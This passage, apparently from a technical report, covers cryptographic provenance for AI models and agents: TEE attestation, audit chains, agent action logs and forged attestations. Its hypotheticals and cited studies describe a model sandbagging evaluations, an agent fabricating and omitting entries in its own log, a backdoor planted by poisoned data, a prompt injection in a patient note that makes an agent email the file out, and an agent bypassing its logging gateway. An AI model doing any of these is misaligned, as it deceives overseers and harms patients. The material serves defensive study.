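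The fine-tuning firm couldn't have used AICert anyway, because the tool accepts only data publicly available online. It also covers only fine-tuning, and no third party had audited it. The project may have stalled. When the software index Ecosyste.ms last checked the code in May 2025, nobody had updated it since June 2024.

On its *AICert* product page, Mithril Security promises "irrefutable proof" of a model's origin, including proof that the model wasn't trained on biased or copyrighted data. A digest can't show that data is unbiased or free of copyrighted material. The company is more careful in its documentation, where it says AICert is no "silver bullet" and leaves it to users and the AI community to inspect the code and data.

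### Proving facts about secret data

The clinic may want to know more about the training notes than their digest. If most of its patients are over 70, for instance, it will want to know how many of the notes are about older people. The firm can't show the clinic the notes, but a measured program could count the ones about older people and sign the result.

Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, built a system for this with four programs, each in its own SGX enclave (a protected area for a single program):

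| Program | What it measures | What the signed result links |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | A property such as the share of women | Dataset digest and property |
| Training | Nothing further; it trains the model | Digests of the dataset, settings, model design and finished model |
| Metric | Accuracy, fairness, or resistance to manipulated inputs | Digests of the model and test set, and the result |
| Inference | Nothing further; it runs the model | Digests of the model, input and answer |

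A verifier links results that share a digest. The clinic could learn that a certain summary came from weights w, that the firm trained w on notes n1, that 40% of those notes concern people over 70, and that w reached a certain accuracy on a test set. To prevent the firm from substituting an easy test set, an organisation the clinic trusts can sign the digest of a good one.

Each measurement is a short Python script, so adding a new property is easy. But a dishonest firm could also write a script that always reports 40%, regardless of the data. Laminator's verifier therefore keeps a list of approved enclaves and the claims it accepts from each, and rejects everything else. In the prototype, this list is part of the verifier's code.

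Duddu and colleagues tested Laminator on census records, photos of faces and film reviews, using six models with between 12,290 and 14.7 million parameters. Hashing and signing made measuring a dataset take at most 2.05% longer, training at most 0.32% longer and accuracy testing at most 0.35% longer. The baseline was the same job already running in an enclave, so these figures leave out the time added by the enclave itself and by working without a GPU. A film-review classifier with only 2 million parameters took 59 hours to train.

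For single answers, the overhead was between 39% and 3,955%. A quote takes roughly 30 milliseconds, and the smallest model finished its task in less than one millisecond. Duddu and colleagues suggest attesting to a signing key once, then using it to sign each answer in software. They list the remaining overhead as 0.17–1.17%, but their own timings give 17–117%. Much of this comes from rehashing the model for every answer, which a server could avoid by hashing it once when it loads. The percentage overhead is also smaller for slower models. If a language model takes two seconds to write a summary, a 30-millisecond quote adds 1.5%.

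### Testing secret weights with secret questions

The clinic's auditor has a copy of the weights, but many firms would refuse to hand theirs over. Auditors also have a reason to keep their test questions secret, because a firm that sees the questions can train its model to answer them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use a TEE as neutral ground:

1. The TEE starts from a public software image, creates a key pair and produces an attestation containing the public key.
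2. The firm checks the attestation and encrypts its weights for the TEE.
3. The auditor checks the same attestation and encrypts the test program and questions for the TEE.
4. The TEE decrypts and hashes everything, then runs the test in a sandbox, a restricted area from which neither the model nor the test program can interfere with the rest.
5. It releases a single overall score, publishes a signed result in a transparency log and shuts down.

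The signed result ties the score to the exact weights without revealing them:

```
( SHA-256(weights), SHA-256(test program and questions), score )
```

The digest is safe to publish because nobody can guess the weights. When the firm offers the model to customers, a second TEE downloads this result from the log, hashes the weights it has loaded, and stops if the digests differ. It can also sign each answer together with the prompt, the weights' digest and the score. The clinic then has evidence that the model summarising its notes is the one that received the score, without having seen the weights or the evaluation questions.

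The signed values must include the score. The paper's text includes it, but the audit pseudocode leaves it out. A program that followed the pseudocode literally would let someone publish a false score next to a genuine attestation.

This design also makes it harder for the firm to run a test twenty times and publish the best score. Every run uses a new key, so the auditor has to encrypt the questions again and knows how many runs there were. But outsiders can't judge secret questions, so they have to trust the auditor or the regulator that agreed to the test.

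Schnabl and colleagues tested the idea on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no access to a GPU. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, quantized to 4 bits to save memory, and gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, XSum asks for summaries of news articles, and ToxicChat checks whether users can provoke toxic replies. For comparison, they ran the same model without an enclave, and a 16-bit version on a GPU:

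| | Enclave | Processor without enclave | GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| XSum similarity to reference summary | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave made little difference to the scores. The model scored lower than the GPU version mostly because of quantization and a shorter input limit. The enclave slowed text generation by only 10%, but it needed a larger machine, which doubled the hourly price.

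The paper's introduction gives the cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that figure is for the processor without an enclave. With the enclave, the cost was about 48 times that of the GPU. At the enclave's speed, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours, compared with 8 minutes on the GPU, so the prototype suits only short tests of small models.

Schnabl and colleagues estimate that confidential GPUs would reduce the overhead to about five times. Even that estimate looks pessimistic, because Asad and Grunseid found at most a 39% loss of throughput on a confidential GPU.

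If a model is too large for the TEE, the firm can have a TEE quantize it and sign a record linking the digests of the original and quantized versions. The auditor then tests the quantized version. Schnabl and colleagues treat the result as a valid approximation for the original, which is reasonable if the firm is honest, but a dishonest firm could prepare weights that behave badly before quantization and well after it, the reverse of the attacks Sharif cites.

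Amazon makes the Nitro hardware and runs the data centre, so the firm and the auditor both have to trust Amazon. They could repeat the audit on several makers' TEEs, and readers could then rely on whichever maker they trust. But each additional TEE receives the weights and questions, and a flaw in any TEE could leak both.

### A true record of a bad recipe

Suppose a contractor that types up the hospital's notes adds a few hundred false examples to them. In each one, the note contains a rare phrase and the summary leaves out the patient's allergies. The model learns to leave out allergies when it sees the phrase. The cleaning program hashes the false examples along with the rest, and the training program records exactly what it did. The test questions don't contain the phrase, so the model gets a good score. Every record is true and every digest matches, but the clinic's doctors will miss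 allergies whenever the phrase appears in a note.

The same thing happens if the open-weight model already had a hidden behaviour when its publisher signed it. Record B then correctly shows that the firm started from that model.

The main objection to provenance chains is that they can show a computation ran without showing that it did what it was supposed to do. The people who build them largely accept this. Duddu and colleagues write that attestation "guarantees the computations done, not their correctness". Their example is differential privacy, a training method that adds random noise so that a model reveals little about any one person. A chain can show that a firm ran a program for this method, but the program may contain a bug that leaves people's privacy unprotected. Aguirre and Millet are less consistent. They list the absence of backdoors among the things a verifier can confirm,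 but later acknowledge that their project doesn't address how to detect poisoned models or datasets.

Adding an evaluation to the chain doesn't remove the objection. Schnabl and colleagues cite research on models that deliberately underperform during evaluations. An attested score from such a model would be accurately recorded but misleading.

The chain still helps people find the cause after something goes wrong. Suppose the clinic notices the missing allergies. Without the chain, the firm can say that the data centre must have altered the weights, and the data centre can blame the firm. The firm can also remove the false examples before giving investigators a copy of its training notes. With the chain, investigators can confirm that the weights on the server are the ones that came out of training. They can also hash the notes they receive and reject any copy that doesn't match n1.

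The investigators can then search the notes for examples that mention allergies, remove the suspicious ones, and repeat the fine-tuning with the recorded code and settings. The remaining examples won't affect the weights in exactly the same way as before, but the investigators only need to see whether the fault disappears. If it remains, the most likely causes are the open-weight model and the training code.

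The chain can also help establish who was responsible. If the contractor signed the notes it delivered, the false examples can be traced to it. If it didn't, the chain ends with the firm, which accepted the notes without a signature. Spoczynski and colleagues expect some firms to omit or misdescribe their sources, so a customer should decide in advance which inputs need a signature.

This reply is convincing about accountability, and the prospect of an investigation may deter a contractor who can be identified. It is much less useful to a clinic that has to decide today whether the summaries are safe.

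It also works only if somebody keeps the training notes, because investigators can't search a digest for false examples. Privacy rules may require the firm to delete the notes after training, but the hospital could keep the exact copy the firm used, since it is already responsible for the original records.

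## Recording what an AI agent did

So far the clinic has verified only what the server loaded. Now suppose the firm turns its summariser into an agent, a program in which the model's output triggers actions through tools. The agent's tools can open a patient's file, save a summary in it and email a letter to another practice.

On Monday the agent summarises forty notes. On Tuesday an attacker has planted a sentence in one note telling the agent to email the patient's file to an outside address, and the agent does so. The server reports the same measurements on both days because it is running the same software and weights. The agent's actions also depend on the text it reads, which the measurements don't cover.

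### The operator's own log

The firm would normally look in its activity log, a file to which the software adds a line for every tool call. An employee with server access can edit this file. So can an intruder who has taken over the machine, or the agent itself if one of its tools can write files. Siddique (2026) argues in *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* that such a log is only as trustworthy as the party who keeps it.

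Signing the entries doesn't help much if the key is on the same machine. *Hardware-attested MCP runtime*, a page by developers of software that checks agents' tool calls, points out that anyone with the key can build a new, valid log later. An older defence, which *NovaFabric* (2026) credits to Schneier and Kelsey, protects the entries made before a break-in. The software derives a new key after each entry and deletes the old one, so someone who breaks in after entry 100 can't alter the first 100 undetected. But the firm created the first key and could have kept a copy, which would let it rewrite the log.

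The recorder can also write false entries from the start. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with 28 omissions and fabrications in a log that an agent's control software kept about itself. A hash chain, in which each entry contains the digest of the one before, detected none of them because it reveals only changes made after an entry is written. A log kept outside that software exposed all 28. *VOLT Protocol* (2026), a draft format for agent logs, likewise warns that an attacker who controls the recorder can produce a consistent but invented history.

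### What a signed record contains

A better arrangement puts a separate program, called a gateway, between the agent and its tools. The gateway runs in a TEE, receives each tool call, checks it against a policy, and forwards or blocks it. It also writes a record of each call, roughly like this:

```
agent:      patient-summariser, version 2
principal:  the clinic
policy:     SHA-256(policy file)
action:     send_letter, SHA-256(r ‖ address and text)
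verdict:    allowed
number:     1
previous:   SHA-256(record 0)
signature:  made with the gateway's private key
```

The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for. The policy is a list of rules, and one rule here lets the agent send letters about any patient whose file it has opened. The record contains only a commitment to the address and text, made with a random number r.

As in the training chain, the signing key exists only inside the TEE and a quote covers it, so the firm can't sign records it made up. The gateway then registers each record with a SCITT transparency service and keeps the receipt.

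### Three linked records

On Tuesday the gateway writes three records. They appear here in plain text and without most of their fields:

```
record 0   open_file     patient 4411            previous: none
record 1   send_letter   stranger@mail.example   previous: h0
record 2   save_summary  patient 4411            previous: h1

h0 = SHA-256(record 0)
h1 = SHA-256(record 1)
h2 = SHA-256(record 2)
```

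If the firm deletes record 1 to hide the letter, record 2 still contains h1, but the record now before it has the digest h0. The auditor can tell from this mismatch, and from the jump in record numbers from 0 to 2, that a record is missing. If the firm changes record 2 so that it contains h0 and the number 1, the gateway's signature on it no longer verifies. The signature on record 1 also fails if the firm replaces the stranger's address with a harmless one.

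Now suppose the agent had saved the summary first and sent the letter last. The letter is then record 2, and the firm deletes that record. Records 0 and 1 still form a valid chain with correct signatures. Record 1 doesn't refer to record 2, because record 2 didn't exist when the gateway signed record 1. The auditor can't distinguish this chain from one for a session that ended after two actions.

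### Catching a missing end

The gateway can sign a checkpoint that gives the number of records so far and the digest of the last one. A checkpoint for three records would reveal that the letter is missing, but the firm can delete that checkpoint too and show an earlier one for two records. So the auditor needs a copy of the three-record checkpoint from somewhere the firm doesn't control.

An auditor can check a firm's records against an outside log if the firm has to register them there. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts*, a draft standard by Toraman, recommends putting the chain's name in each statement's subject field. The auditor can then request everything in the log under that name and compare it with what the firm handed over. The auditor can also look for a fork, in which the same key has signed two different records with the same number. The log would accept both records,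 because the draft requires it to check only signatures and formatting.

Another draft, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), defines the log's operator as independent of the company running the agent.

Registration reduces the number of records that can go missing, but some still may. If the gateway registers its records once an hour, the firm can switch off the server just after the letter goes out and lose up to an hour of records. The gateway could prevent this by waiting for the log's receipt before forwarding each call. Every action it let through would then have an entry, but each call would take longer, and the agent would stop whenever the log was offline. The entry would also show only that the gateway was about to forward the call, so the gateway would need a second record for the tool's reply.

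A busy service may have several gateways, each with its own chain, and the firm could hide a whole chain. This is more likely since July 2026, when a new release of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way for agents to call tools, let any server instance handle any request. Siddique notes that no single component then has a complete view of the activity. The auditor therefore needs a list of all the gateways, which could come from log entries that each gateway must make when it starts.

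### TRACE

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is an open format for hardware-backed records about agents. OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing for AI, developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, and presented it in June 2026. Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, leads the work. On 25 August the Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts many open-source projects, announced that it would take over TRACE's governance. It also said CoSAI would host the technical work, but Infosecurity Magazine later reported that the Linux Foundation and OPAQUE had removed all mentions of CoSAI from their statements.

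The format mostly combines existing standards. AgenTrust's *TRACE v0.1*, the project's own page, gives a sample record for an agent that processes payments:

| Part of the record | Contents in the sample | Standard it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Envelope | A signed set of claims | EAT |
| Subject | The agent's name | SPIFFE, for identifying programs |
| Model | Maker, name, version, digest of the weights | SPDX or CycloneDX |
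| Runtime | AMD SEV-SNP and a measurement | None listed |
| Policy | Digest of the rules, version, whether they are enforced | None listed |
| Data class | "confidential" | None listed |
| Tool transcript | Digest of the calls and their number, 3 | MCP or A2A, a protocol between agents |
| Build record | Build service and a digest | SLSA |
| Appraisal | A verifier's result | EAR, a draft format for such results |
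| Transparency | Address of a log entry | SCITT |

An auditor with only this record knows that the agent made three calls, but needs the transcript to find out what they were.

The model entry in the sample names a Claude model from Anthropic and gives a digest of its weights. Anthropic doesn't release those weights, so a company that uses the model over the internet can't hash them. The digest would have to come from Anthropic or the service that hosts the model, and the company's TEE couldn't confirm it.

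### The gateway that writes TRACE records

TRACE's reference implementation is a gateway for MCP calls. AgenTrust's *cMCP (Confidential MCP)* describes how it works:

1. When the gateway starts, it includes measurements of its code, policy and settings in an attestation. It makes a new attestation if the policy changes.
2. The agent sends every tool call to the gateway.
3. The gateway checks the call against the policy and allows it, denies it, or blanks out part of it.
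4. It adds the call and the decision to a hash chain.
5. At the end of the session, it signs a TRACE record with a key that never leaves the TEE.

An employee can no longer swap the policy after approval without changing the attested digest. For each call, the newest version of the record lists the tool's name, the class of data and the decision. The clinic would see that the gateway allowed a call to `send_letter`, but the record doesn't include the address.

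In "enforcing" mode, the default, the gateway blocks calls that break the rules. In "advisory" mode it notes the violation but still forwards the call, and in "silent" mode it forwards the call without noting the violation. A record can therefore truthfully list a call as denied even though it went ahead, so a verifier has to check the mode. The gateway can also run on ordinary computers for testing, but its records then have a signature and no hardware evidence.

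By default, the gateway picks the protection, and it checks for a TPM before SEV-SNP or TDX, except on Azure's confidential machines. AgenTrust rates the assurance from a TPM as "medium" and from the other two as "high". If a server has a TPM and either SEV-SNP or TDX, the operator should explicitly choose SEV-SNP or TDX, because a TPM doesn't protect the gateway's memory.

The software is still a preview. According to Siddique in July 2026, the developers had tested its AMD and Intel verifiers on genuine hardware reports, but had not yet done the same for TPMs. They were still working on putting the records into a transparency log. Until they finish, the missing end remains a problem, and the firm can withhold the record of an entire session, because the gateway signs one record per session by default. Operators can have it sign a record for each call instead, but without a log they can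 withhold those too.

The Linux Foundation reports nearly 135,000 downloads of TRACE's software library in ten weeks. This doesn't show how many organisations use it, because automated builds can download the same package repeatedly, and a developer may try it once and never run it in production. The hardware support also comes from companies with a commercial interest, since AMD and Intel make the chips and OPAQUE sells software that runs on them. Siddique says the format should stay open while companies charge for vouching for records at scale, and he acknowledges that this could concentrate trust in a few of them again.

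### The draft on agent receipts

Toraman's draft, an individual proposal like Sharif's, is simpler. It defines one signed record for each action, with a hash chain and registration in any SCITT service:

| | TRACE and its gateway | Toraman's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | A session by default | One action |
| Signing key | Inside a TEE | Any key of the required type |
| Policy | Digest of all the rules | Number of the rule and the verdict |
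| Outside log | In the format; gateway support unfinished in July 2026 | Optional |

The draft doesn't require a TEE, so a firm that controls the signing key can rebuild the chain. Only records already in an outside log would contradict the rebuilt version. The draft's record is also less specific than its summary suggests. The "principal" field gives only a type, such as "human" or "service", and the agent's name is a label that the signer chooses. A verifier needs a separate list to connect the name to a key. Records are supposed to identify the policy, but the draft leaves the policy's digest to a later document. If the firm rewrites rule 7, records from before and after the change refer to it in the same way.

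Toraman's draft forbids anyone who uses it from implying that the records are complete, that the policy was adequate or that the agent acted safely. Its sample software still needs work because it uses an older signature-method code that verifiers following the draft would reject by default.

Neither format keeps the whole conversation. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a format that also includes messages and the model's written reasoning. Investigators could use these to find the planted sentence in Tuesday's note, but the record would contain patient data that somebody has to protect.

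### Actions without a record

If the agent can bypass the gateway to reach the internet, it can send the letter without leaving a trace in the chain. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proves that no check of the chain can reveal this. The unrecorded action changes neither the signed entries nor the checkpoint, so both still verify.

One genuine record of a forbidden call, together with a complete list of what the agent was allowed to do, proves that the agent broke a rule, but even a thousand records of permitted calls don't prove that it never did. To rule out violations, the clinic needs independent records that would have shown them, such as the mail server's own list of outgoing mail. Blocking every other route out of the agent's machine also helps, and AgenTrust offers an experimental Linux sandbox for this.

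OPAQUE's chief executive overstates what TRACE can do when he says it can "prove what [AI agents] actually did". The gateway's evidence covers a call only until the call leaves the gateway. A record can show that the gateway forwarded a request to save a summary, but the tool that received the request may have failed or saved something else. Siddique lists evidence from the tool's side as future work.

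In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. OPAQUE (2026) used the incident to argue for TRACE. However, recording alone would not have stopped the attack, and a gateway would probably have missed whatever the agents did outside their test environment.

### A recorded decision can still be wrong

Tuesday's records show that the gateway applied the approved policy correctly. It checked the letter against the policy, found that the agent had the patient's file open, and allowed the call. The fault was in the policy, which didn't restrict the address. A stricter policy could have blocked the letter, but the record would look equally valid under either policy. Mboizi (2026), in *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents*, notes that TRACE doesn't establish that a model's decisions were correct, safe or lawful.

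The clinic could require a doctor to approve each letter. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) lists a mismatch between the approved and executed actions as one of the threats to such records. The agent might show the doctor a letter to a colleague and then send a different one. Toraman's record includes the approver's name and the time, but not what the approver saw. The doctor's own device could sign a digest of the letter on the screen, and the gateway could refuse to send anything else. But a doctor approving hundreds of letters a day may stop reading them. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* suggests approving a limited batch instead, such as today's referral letters to three named practices, because an auditor can still check each letter against those limits.

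## Forged attestations and machines in unknown hands

A quote is good evidence only if the key that signed it has never left the chip. Suppose the fine-tuning firm has copied such a key from a server in its own office. It routes the clinic's connection to an ordinary, unprotected computer. That computer generates a key pair with public key pk and answers the clinic's nonce with a quote that the firm has made up:

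```
measurement:  m, copied from the log entry for release 14
report data:  SHA-512(nonce ‖ pk)
signature:    made with the copied key
```

All the clinic's checks succeed. The certificates lead to the maker's root because the key came from a genuine chip. The nonce is fresh, pk matches, and m is the measurement in the firm's signed statement, which has a valid receipt. The clinic encrypts its notes for pk, and the firm can copy them.

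The log can't prevent this. Its entry for release 14 gives the correct measurement but doesn't record which machines run the release. The firm can also forge the records of a training run. Each forged record has a valid signature, so the log adds it to the tree. An inclusion proof then confirms that the forgery is in the log, and a consistency proof confirms that nobody has altered it since. Both proofs depend only on the record's bytes, so they can't show whether the signature came from the chip or from someone using a stolen key.

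The log becomes useful once somebody discovers the theft. The maker can revoke the key's certificate, and investigators can search the log for every record that relies on it. They then have to doubt even the machine's genuine records, unless they know those were logged before the theft.

A copied key can sign only as the machine it came from, because the maker's certificate contains that machine's identifier. Several of the remedies below depend on this limit.

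### TEE.fail

In October 2025, *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, reported the theft of attestation keys from Intel machines that had all current security updates. The attack required physical access to the server and equipment costing under $1,000, with parts available second-hand. Earlier research had put the equipment cost for this kind of theft at around $170,000. The researchers used the stolen keys to sign false attestations for software running without any protection.

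Intel's standard verification accepted the forged quotes. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on the research forum ethresear.ch, one contained nonsensical measurements and still received the highest trust level. The post reports an attack time of about 15 minutes. Its author works for Ritual, a company building a blockchain that uses TEEs, and says the problems described also apply to Ritual.

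Chuang and colleagues also passed NVIDIA's GPU check while running two applications outside any TEE, one of them a chat interface for a language model. They presented a GPU report from a different computer as their own. Measured software normally ties a processor to its own GPU, but an attacker with a forged processor quote doesn't have to run that software. An AI service that relies on both reports is therefore as exposed as it would be if the GPU's own key were weak, although the attack doesn't reveal a weakness in that key.

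The team also recovered secret keys from a program inside a virtual machine on AMD's newest server processors. A month earlier, several of the same researchers had announced WireTap, a similar attack on older Intel servers. They used a forged attestation to join the test version of a blockchain network, which then sent them the secret that protects its data.

The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research. That is only mildly reassuring, because a forged quote looks genuine to whoever checks it.

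Fabricked, an attack on AMD's SEV-SNP that researchers presented in 2026, needs no physical access. Tom's Hardware reports that it lets a malicious cloud host read and change a protected virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation reports. SEV-SNP exists to protect customers from a malicious host, so this flaw is within its scope. Guards and locked buildings don't help, because the attacker is the company that runs the host.

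### What the chip makers promise

Intel's response, *TEE.fail* (2025), repeats that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the same and adds that AMD plans no mitigations.

A technical paper from Intel (2025) lists the company's memory protection as covering software attacks that read data, change it, or replace it with an older copy. For physical attacks, it lists only partial protection of secrecy. Protection against physical changes is partial or absent, depending on the mode, and there is none against replacing data with an older copy.

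Chuang and colleagues say Intel told them that it can't repair existing processors with microcode, the low-level updates that fix many other flaws. The researchers expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Software inside a TEE can add defences, but The Hacker News reports that these are likely to be expensive.

A vendor may still release updates for an attack it calls out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another attack that requires physical access, and the company released updates for it in December 2025 even though it fell outside the threat model. Customers can't count on such updates, however. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, which covers a different physical attack, AMD again announces no mitigations.

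### Who controls the building?

Chip makers assume that the operator keeps attackers away from the machines, but many provenance schemes use attestation because the verifier doesn't trust the operator. How much TEE.fail matters therefore depends on whom the verifier is worried about.

The chip makers' assumption is reasonable for a customer of a large cloud company who worries about its other tenants. Those tenants may run programs on the same server, but they can't open its case. Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of physical access control, according to the ethresear.ch post. The remaining physical risk is mainly an employee who gets a short time alone with a server.

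Even this customer should check which machine is answering. An attacker could buy a server of the same type, copy its key at home, redirect the customer's traffic and pose as the cloud company. The customer can prevent this by accepting quotes only from machines that the cloud company has identified as its own.

Attestation alone is weak evidence when the owner is willing to tamper with the hardware. A regulator may want to know whether a company trained a model on the data it declared. The company owns the data centre, so it controls who enters and has as much time with the machines as it likes. It can copy keys from its own servers, train on different data, and sign records that describe the declared run. These records will pass the regulator's checks even if the log and all its witnesses are honest. A signed promise from the company that its building is secure adds nothing, because the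 company is the party under investigation.

The clinic's position is between these two, because it may trust the data centre but not the firm. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) points out that a company running a service knows where its servers are, but its customers can't verify this. If the firm moved its service from the rented server to one in its office, the clinic would still receive a valid attestation.

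The attacks led several projects to change their rules. Before TEE.fail, some blockchain networks let anyone with a valid attestation join. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* found that every network that published a response either already had further admission checks or added them afterwards.

### Vouching for particular machines

The main remedies add a statement about who has the machine:

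| Remedy | What is signed | Who signs | Whom the verifier must also trust | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform Ownership Endorsement | A machine's identifier and its owner's name | The owner, cloud company or fleet manager | The signer, to keep accurate records and guard the machine | Draft format; first tool released |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | Two linked quotes | The TEE, and a TPM certified by the cloud company | The cloud company, to certify only its own machines and guard them | Research prototype |
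| Proof of Cloud registry | A machine's identifier and location | Members of an alliance | The members who check the machine | Checks by people have begun; more automated levels have not |
| List of approved machines | Machine identifiers | Whoever runs the service or keeps its log | Whoever compiles the list | In use at Apple and Meta |
| Seals and inspection | A report on a sealed machine | An inspector | The inspector and the seal | Established in other fields; not a standard cloud feature |

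Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, define Intel's format. Leaving out technical fields, an endorsement looks like this:

```
if the platform instance ID is:  7c41...
then the owner is:               cloud.example
valid:                           2 June 2026 to 2 June 2031
signature:                       made with the signer's private key
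```

The platform instance ID is also in the certificate that Intel issues for the machine's key. The verifier takes the ID from the quote and looks for an endorsement with the same ID. If the firm copies the key from its office server, it can make up any measurements but can't change the ID in Intel's certificate. The cloud company has never endorsed that ID, so the clinic rejects the quote.

Intel doesn't sign endorsements, and the draft leaves verifiers to decide which signers to trust and has no way to revoke a single endorsement. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026) warn in *Mind the Gap* that if a dishonest operator moves an endorsed machine out of the building, the machine keeps passing verification until the endorsement expires or the provider updates its inventory. Intel's tool gives endorsements a default lifetime of five years, which is far too long for this purpose, and Bronk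 and colleagues advise shorter periods.

The operator can reset a machine to give it a new ID, for instance when selling it. The old endorsement then no longer matches the machine. But a thief who copied the old key before the reset could still use it alongside a saved copy of the old endorsement. To prevent this, the verifier should get current endorsements directly from the provider, and the maker should revoke the old certificate.

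In July 2026 the format was still an internet draft. Benny_Intel, a company moderator, announced the first version of a tool that extracts the IDs in a forum post in *Platform Ownership Endorsements*. None of the hosting companies surveyed in the ethresear.ch post had adopted the endorsements.

Some cloud companies already sign something similar. Microsoft certifies the virtual TPM key in each confidential virtual machine on Azure, which identifies the machine as one of Azure's. Amazon itself signs the attestations of its Nitro Enclaves. Google signs attestation results for Confidential Space, a service that runs containers. But at the time of the ethresear.ch post, Google offered no signature that tied an ordinary confidential virtual machine to its data centres, although it was reportedly working on one.

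### Linking two quotes

Rezabek and colleagues propose Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), which uses evidence from both the chip maker and the cloud company. Most of the team works at Flashbots, whose BuilderNet system was among those that Chuang and colleagues attacked. On a server where the customer installs all the software, DCEA works roughly as follows:

1. The server's physical TPM records measurements of the firmware, the hypervisor and a virtual TPM program.
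2. The physical TPM makes the virtual TPM's signing key available only if these measurements are the approved ones.
3. The confidential virtual machine puts a digest of the matching public key in its own quote.
4. The verifier sends a nonce and receives a quote from the TEE and another from the virtual TPM.
5. It checks that the cloud company certified the physical TPM, that the key digest matches, and that both quotes agree about how the virtual machine started.

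Checking that the two quotes' keys, nonces and measurements agree defends against a firm that runs the virtual machine in its office and forwards every TPM request to a real cloud server. The quotes would then come from different machines, and the firm would have to make them agree. Verifiers can also limit the reply time, because forwarding requests over a long distance causes a delay.

The design treats the cloud company as a neutral third party that would lose more from a scandal than it could gain by tampering. This assumption is plausible for the clinic but fails for the regulator, which may be investigating the same company that certifies the TPM.

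DCEA also gives evidence about the hypervisor, which Intel's endorsements don't cover. Its security argument assumes that attackers can't forge the chip's signatures, but someone who has copied a key from a server elsewhere can, so it would be safer to check the machine's ID against a list as well. The prototype runs on Intel servers at Google Cloud. It can't yet work fully with AMD's SEV-SNP, which has no registers for measurements taken after launch. If the cloud company runs the host software and the virtual TPM itself, the link between the two quotes depends on the company's honesty.

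### Registries and approved lists

Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach use the term "proof of cloud" for any cryptographic evidence that a machine is in a known provider's facility. An industry group, the Proof of Cloud Alliance, uses the same term for its database of checked machines. zkVerify (2025), a member, describes the database as a public registry that links hardware identities to physical facilities.

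The alliance plans three levels of verification. At the first, people verify that a provider controls a particular machine. The second would use DCEA, and the third would monitor machines continuously. Only the first was operating at the time of the ethresear.ch post, and the alliance's promised public log had no search interface. Checking every processor in person would also be very slow for a data centre with thousands of them.

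According to iExec's *Proof of Cloud*, several independent members must agree that a machine is "safe and untampered". Requiring several signatures makes it harder for one dishonest member to approve a fake location. But a member's visit to a machine provides no evidence about what happens to it afterward.

A service can also keep its own list of machines, as Apple does in its ledger of the Google machines in Private Cloud Compute and Meta does with the permitted machines in its log. Even a perfectly forged quote fails if it carries an unlisted machine's identifier. The list gives no protection if somebody copies the key from a listed machine, so it works best when outsiders can't get near those machines and the person who compiles the list has no reason to cheat.

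### Seals and inspections

The regulator needs someone independent of the owner to watch the hardware. An inspector could examine a server, close it with a seal that nobody can remove without visible damage, and sign a report listing the seal number and the machine's ID. Nuclear inspectors use seals this way. Some hardware security modules, the devices where banks keep signing keys, erase their keys if someone opens the case.

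The inspector has to seal the server before the owner can tamper with it, because the server may look normal once somebody has copied a key and removed the equipment. Technicians also replace failed parts regularly, so the inspector would have to attend repairs or reseal the machine after each one.

Random inspections can catch large-scale tampering that leaves traces. If an owner has tampered with 1,000 of 10,000 servers, an inspector who examines 50 at random has a 99.5% chance of finding at least one. If the owner has tampered with only ten, the chance is about 5%.

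Intel's format could carry the inspector's result because it lets someone other than the owner sign. An inspectorate could endorse each sealed machine until the next scheduled visit. The regulator would then rely on its own inspectors rather than the owner's word, although it would still have to trust the chip maker.

A more distant possibility is a chip that protects its keys even in an attacker's hands. Researchers in one programme want to regenerate a signing key from tiny physical variations in the silicon instead of storing it, because probing tends to destroy those variations. The ethresear.ch post predicts that this work will take years, and complete TEEs built on such ideas are further away.

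### Signed firmware that nobody can audit

Even in a guarded building, a confidential virtual machine depends on virtual firmware the cloud company supplies. Google publishes the firmware binary and signs its measurement, so a customer can confirm that a virtual machine started with the file Google intended.

According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Google doesn't publish the source code for its version of the firmware, and outsiders can't reproduce the build. A researcher has to disassemble the firmware to find out what it does.

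The file also doesn't identify Google's hardware. According to the post, someone could download it, start it on an Intel server in a basement, and get an attestation that looks just like one from a Google data centre.

The host also supplies configuration tables when a virtual machine starts, and these can contain code that the guest's kernel runs. Google publishes no signed reference values for them. According to the post, a host could use malicious tables to access protected memory, and the security company Edgeless Systems reproduced such an attack on AMD hardware. Intel's TDX can measure the tables, but without reference values the customer can't tell whether a measurement is good. A back door in the tables could be much harder to find afterwards than one in the published firmware, which would leave a file for investigators to examine.

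On Azure, Intel's launch measurement covers a layer of Microsoft software that sits between the hardware and the customer's virtual machine, rather than the customer's operating system. Microsoft has published the layer's source code, but without a reproducible build, customers can't confirm that the running layer matches it.

### Orders from a government

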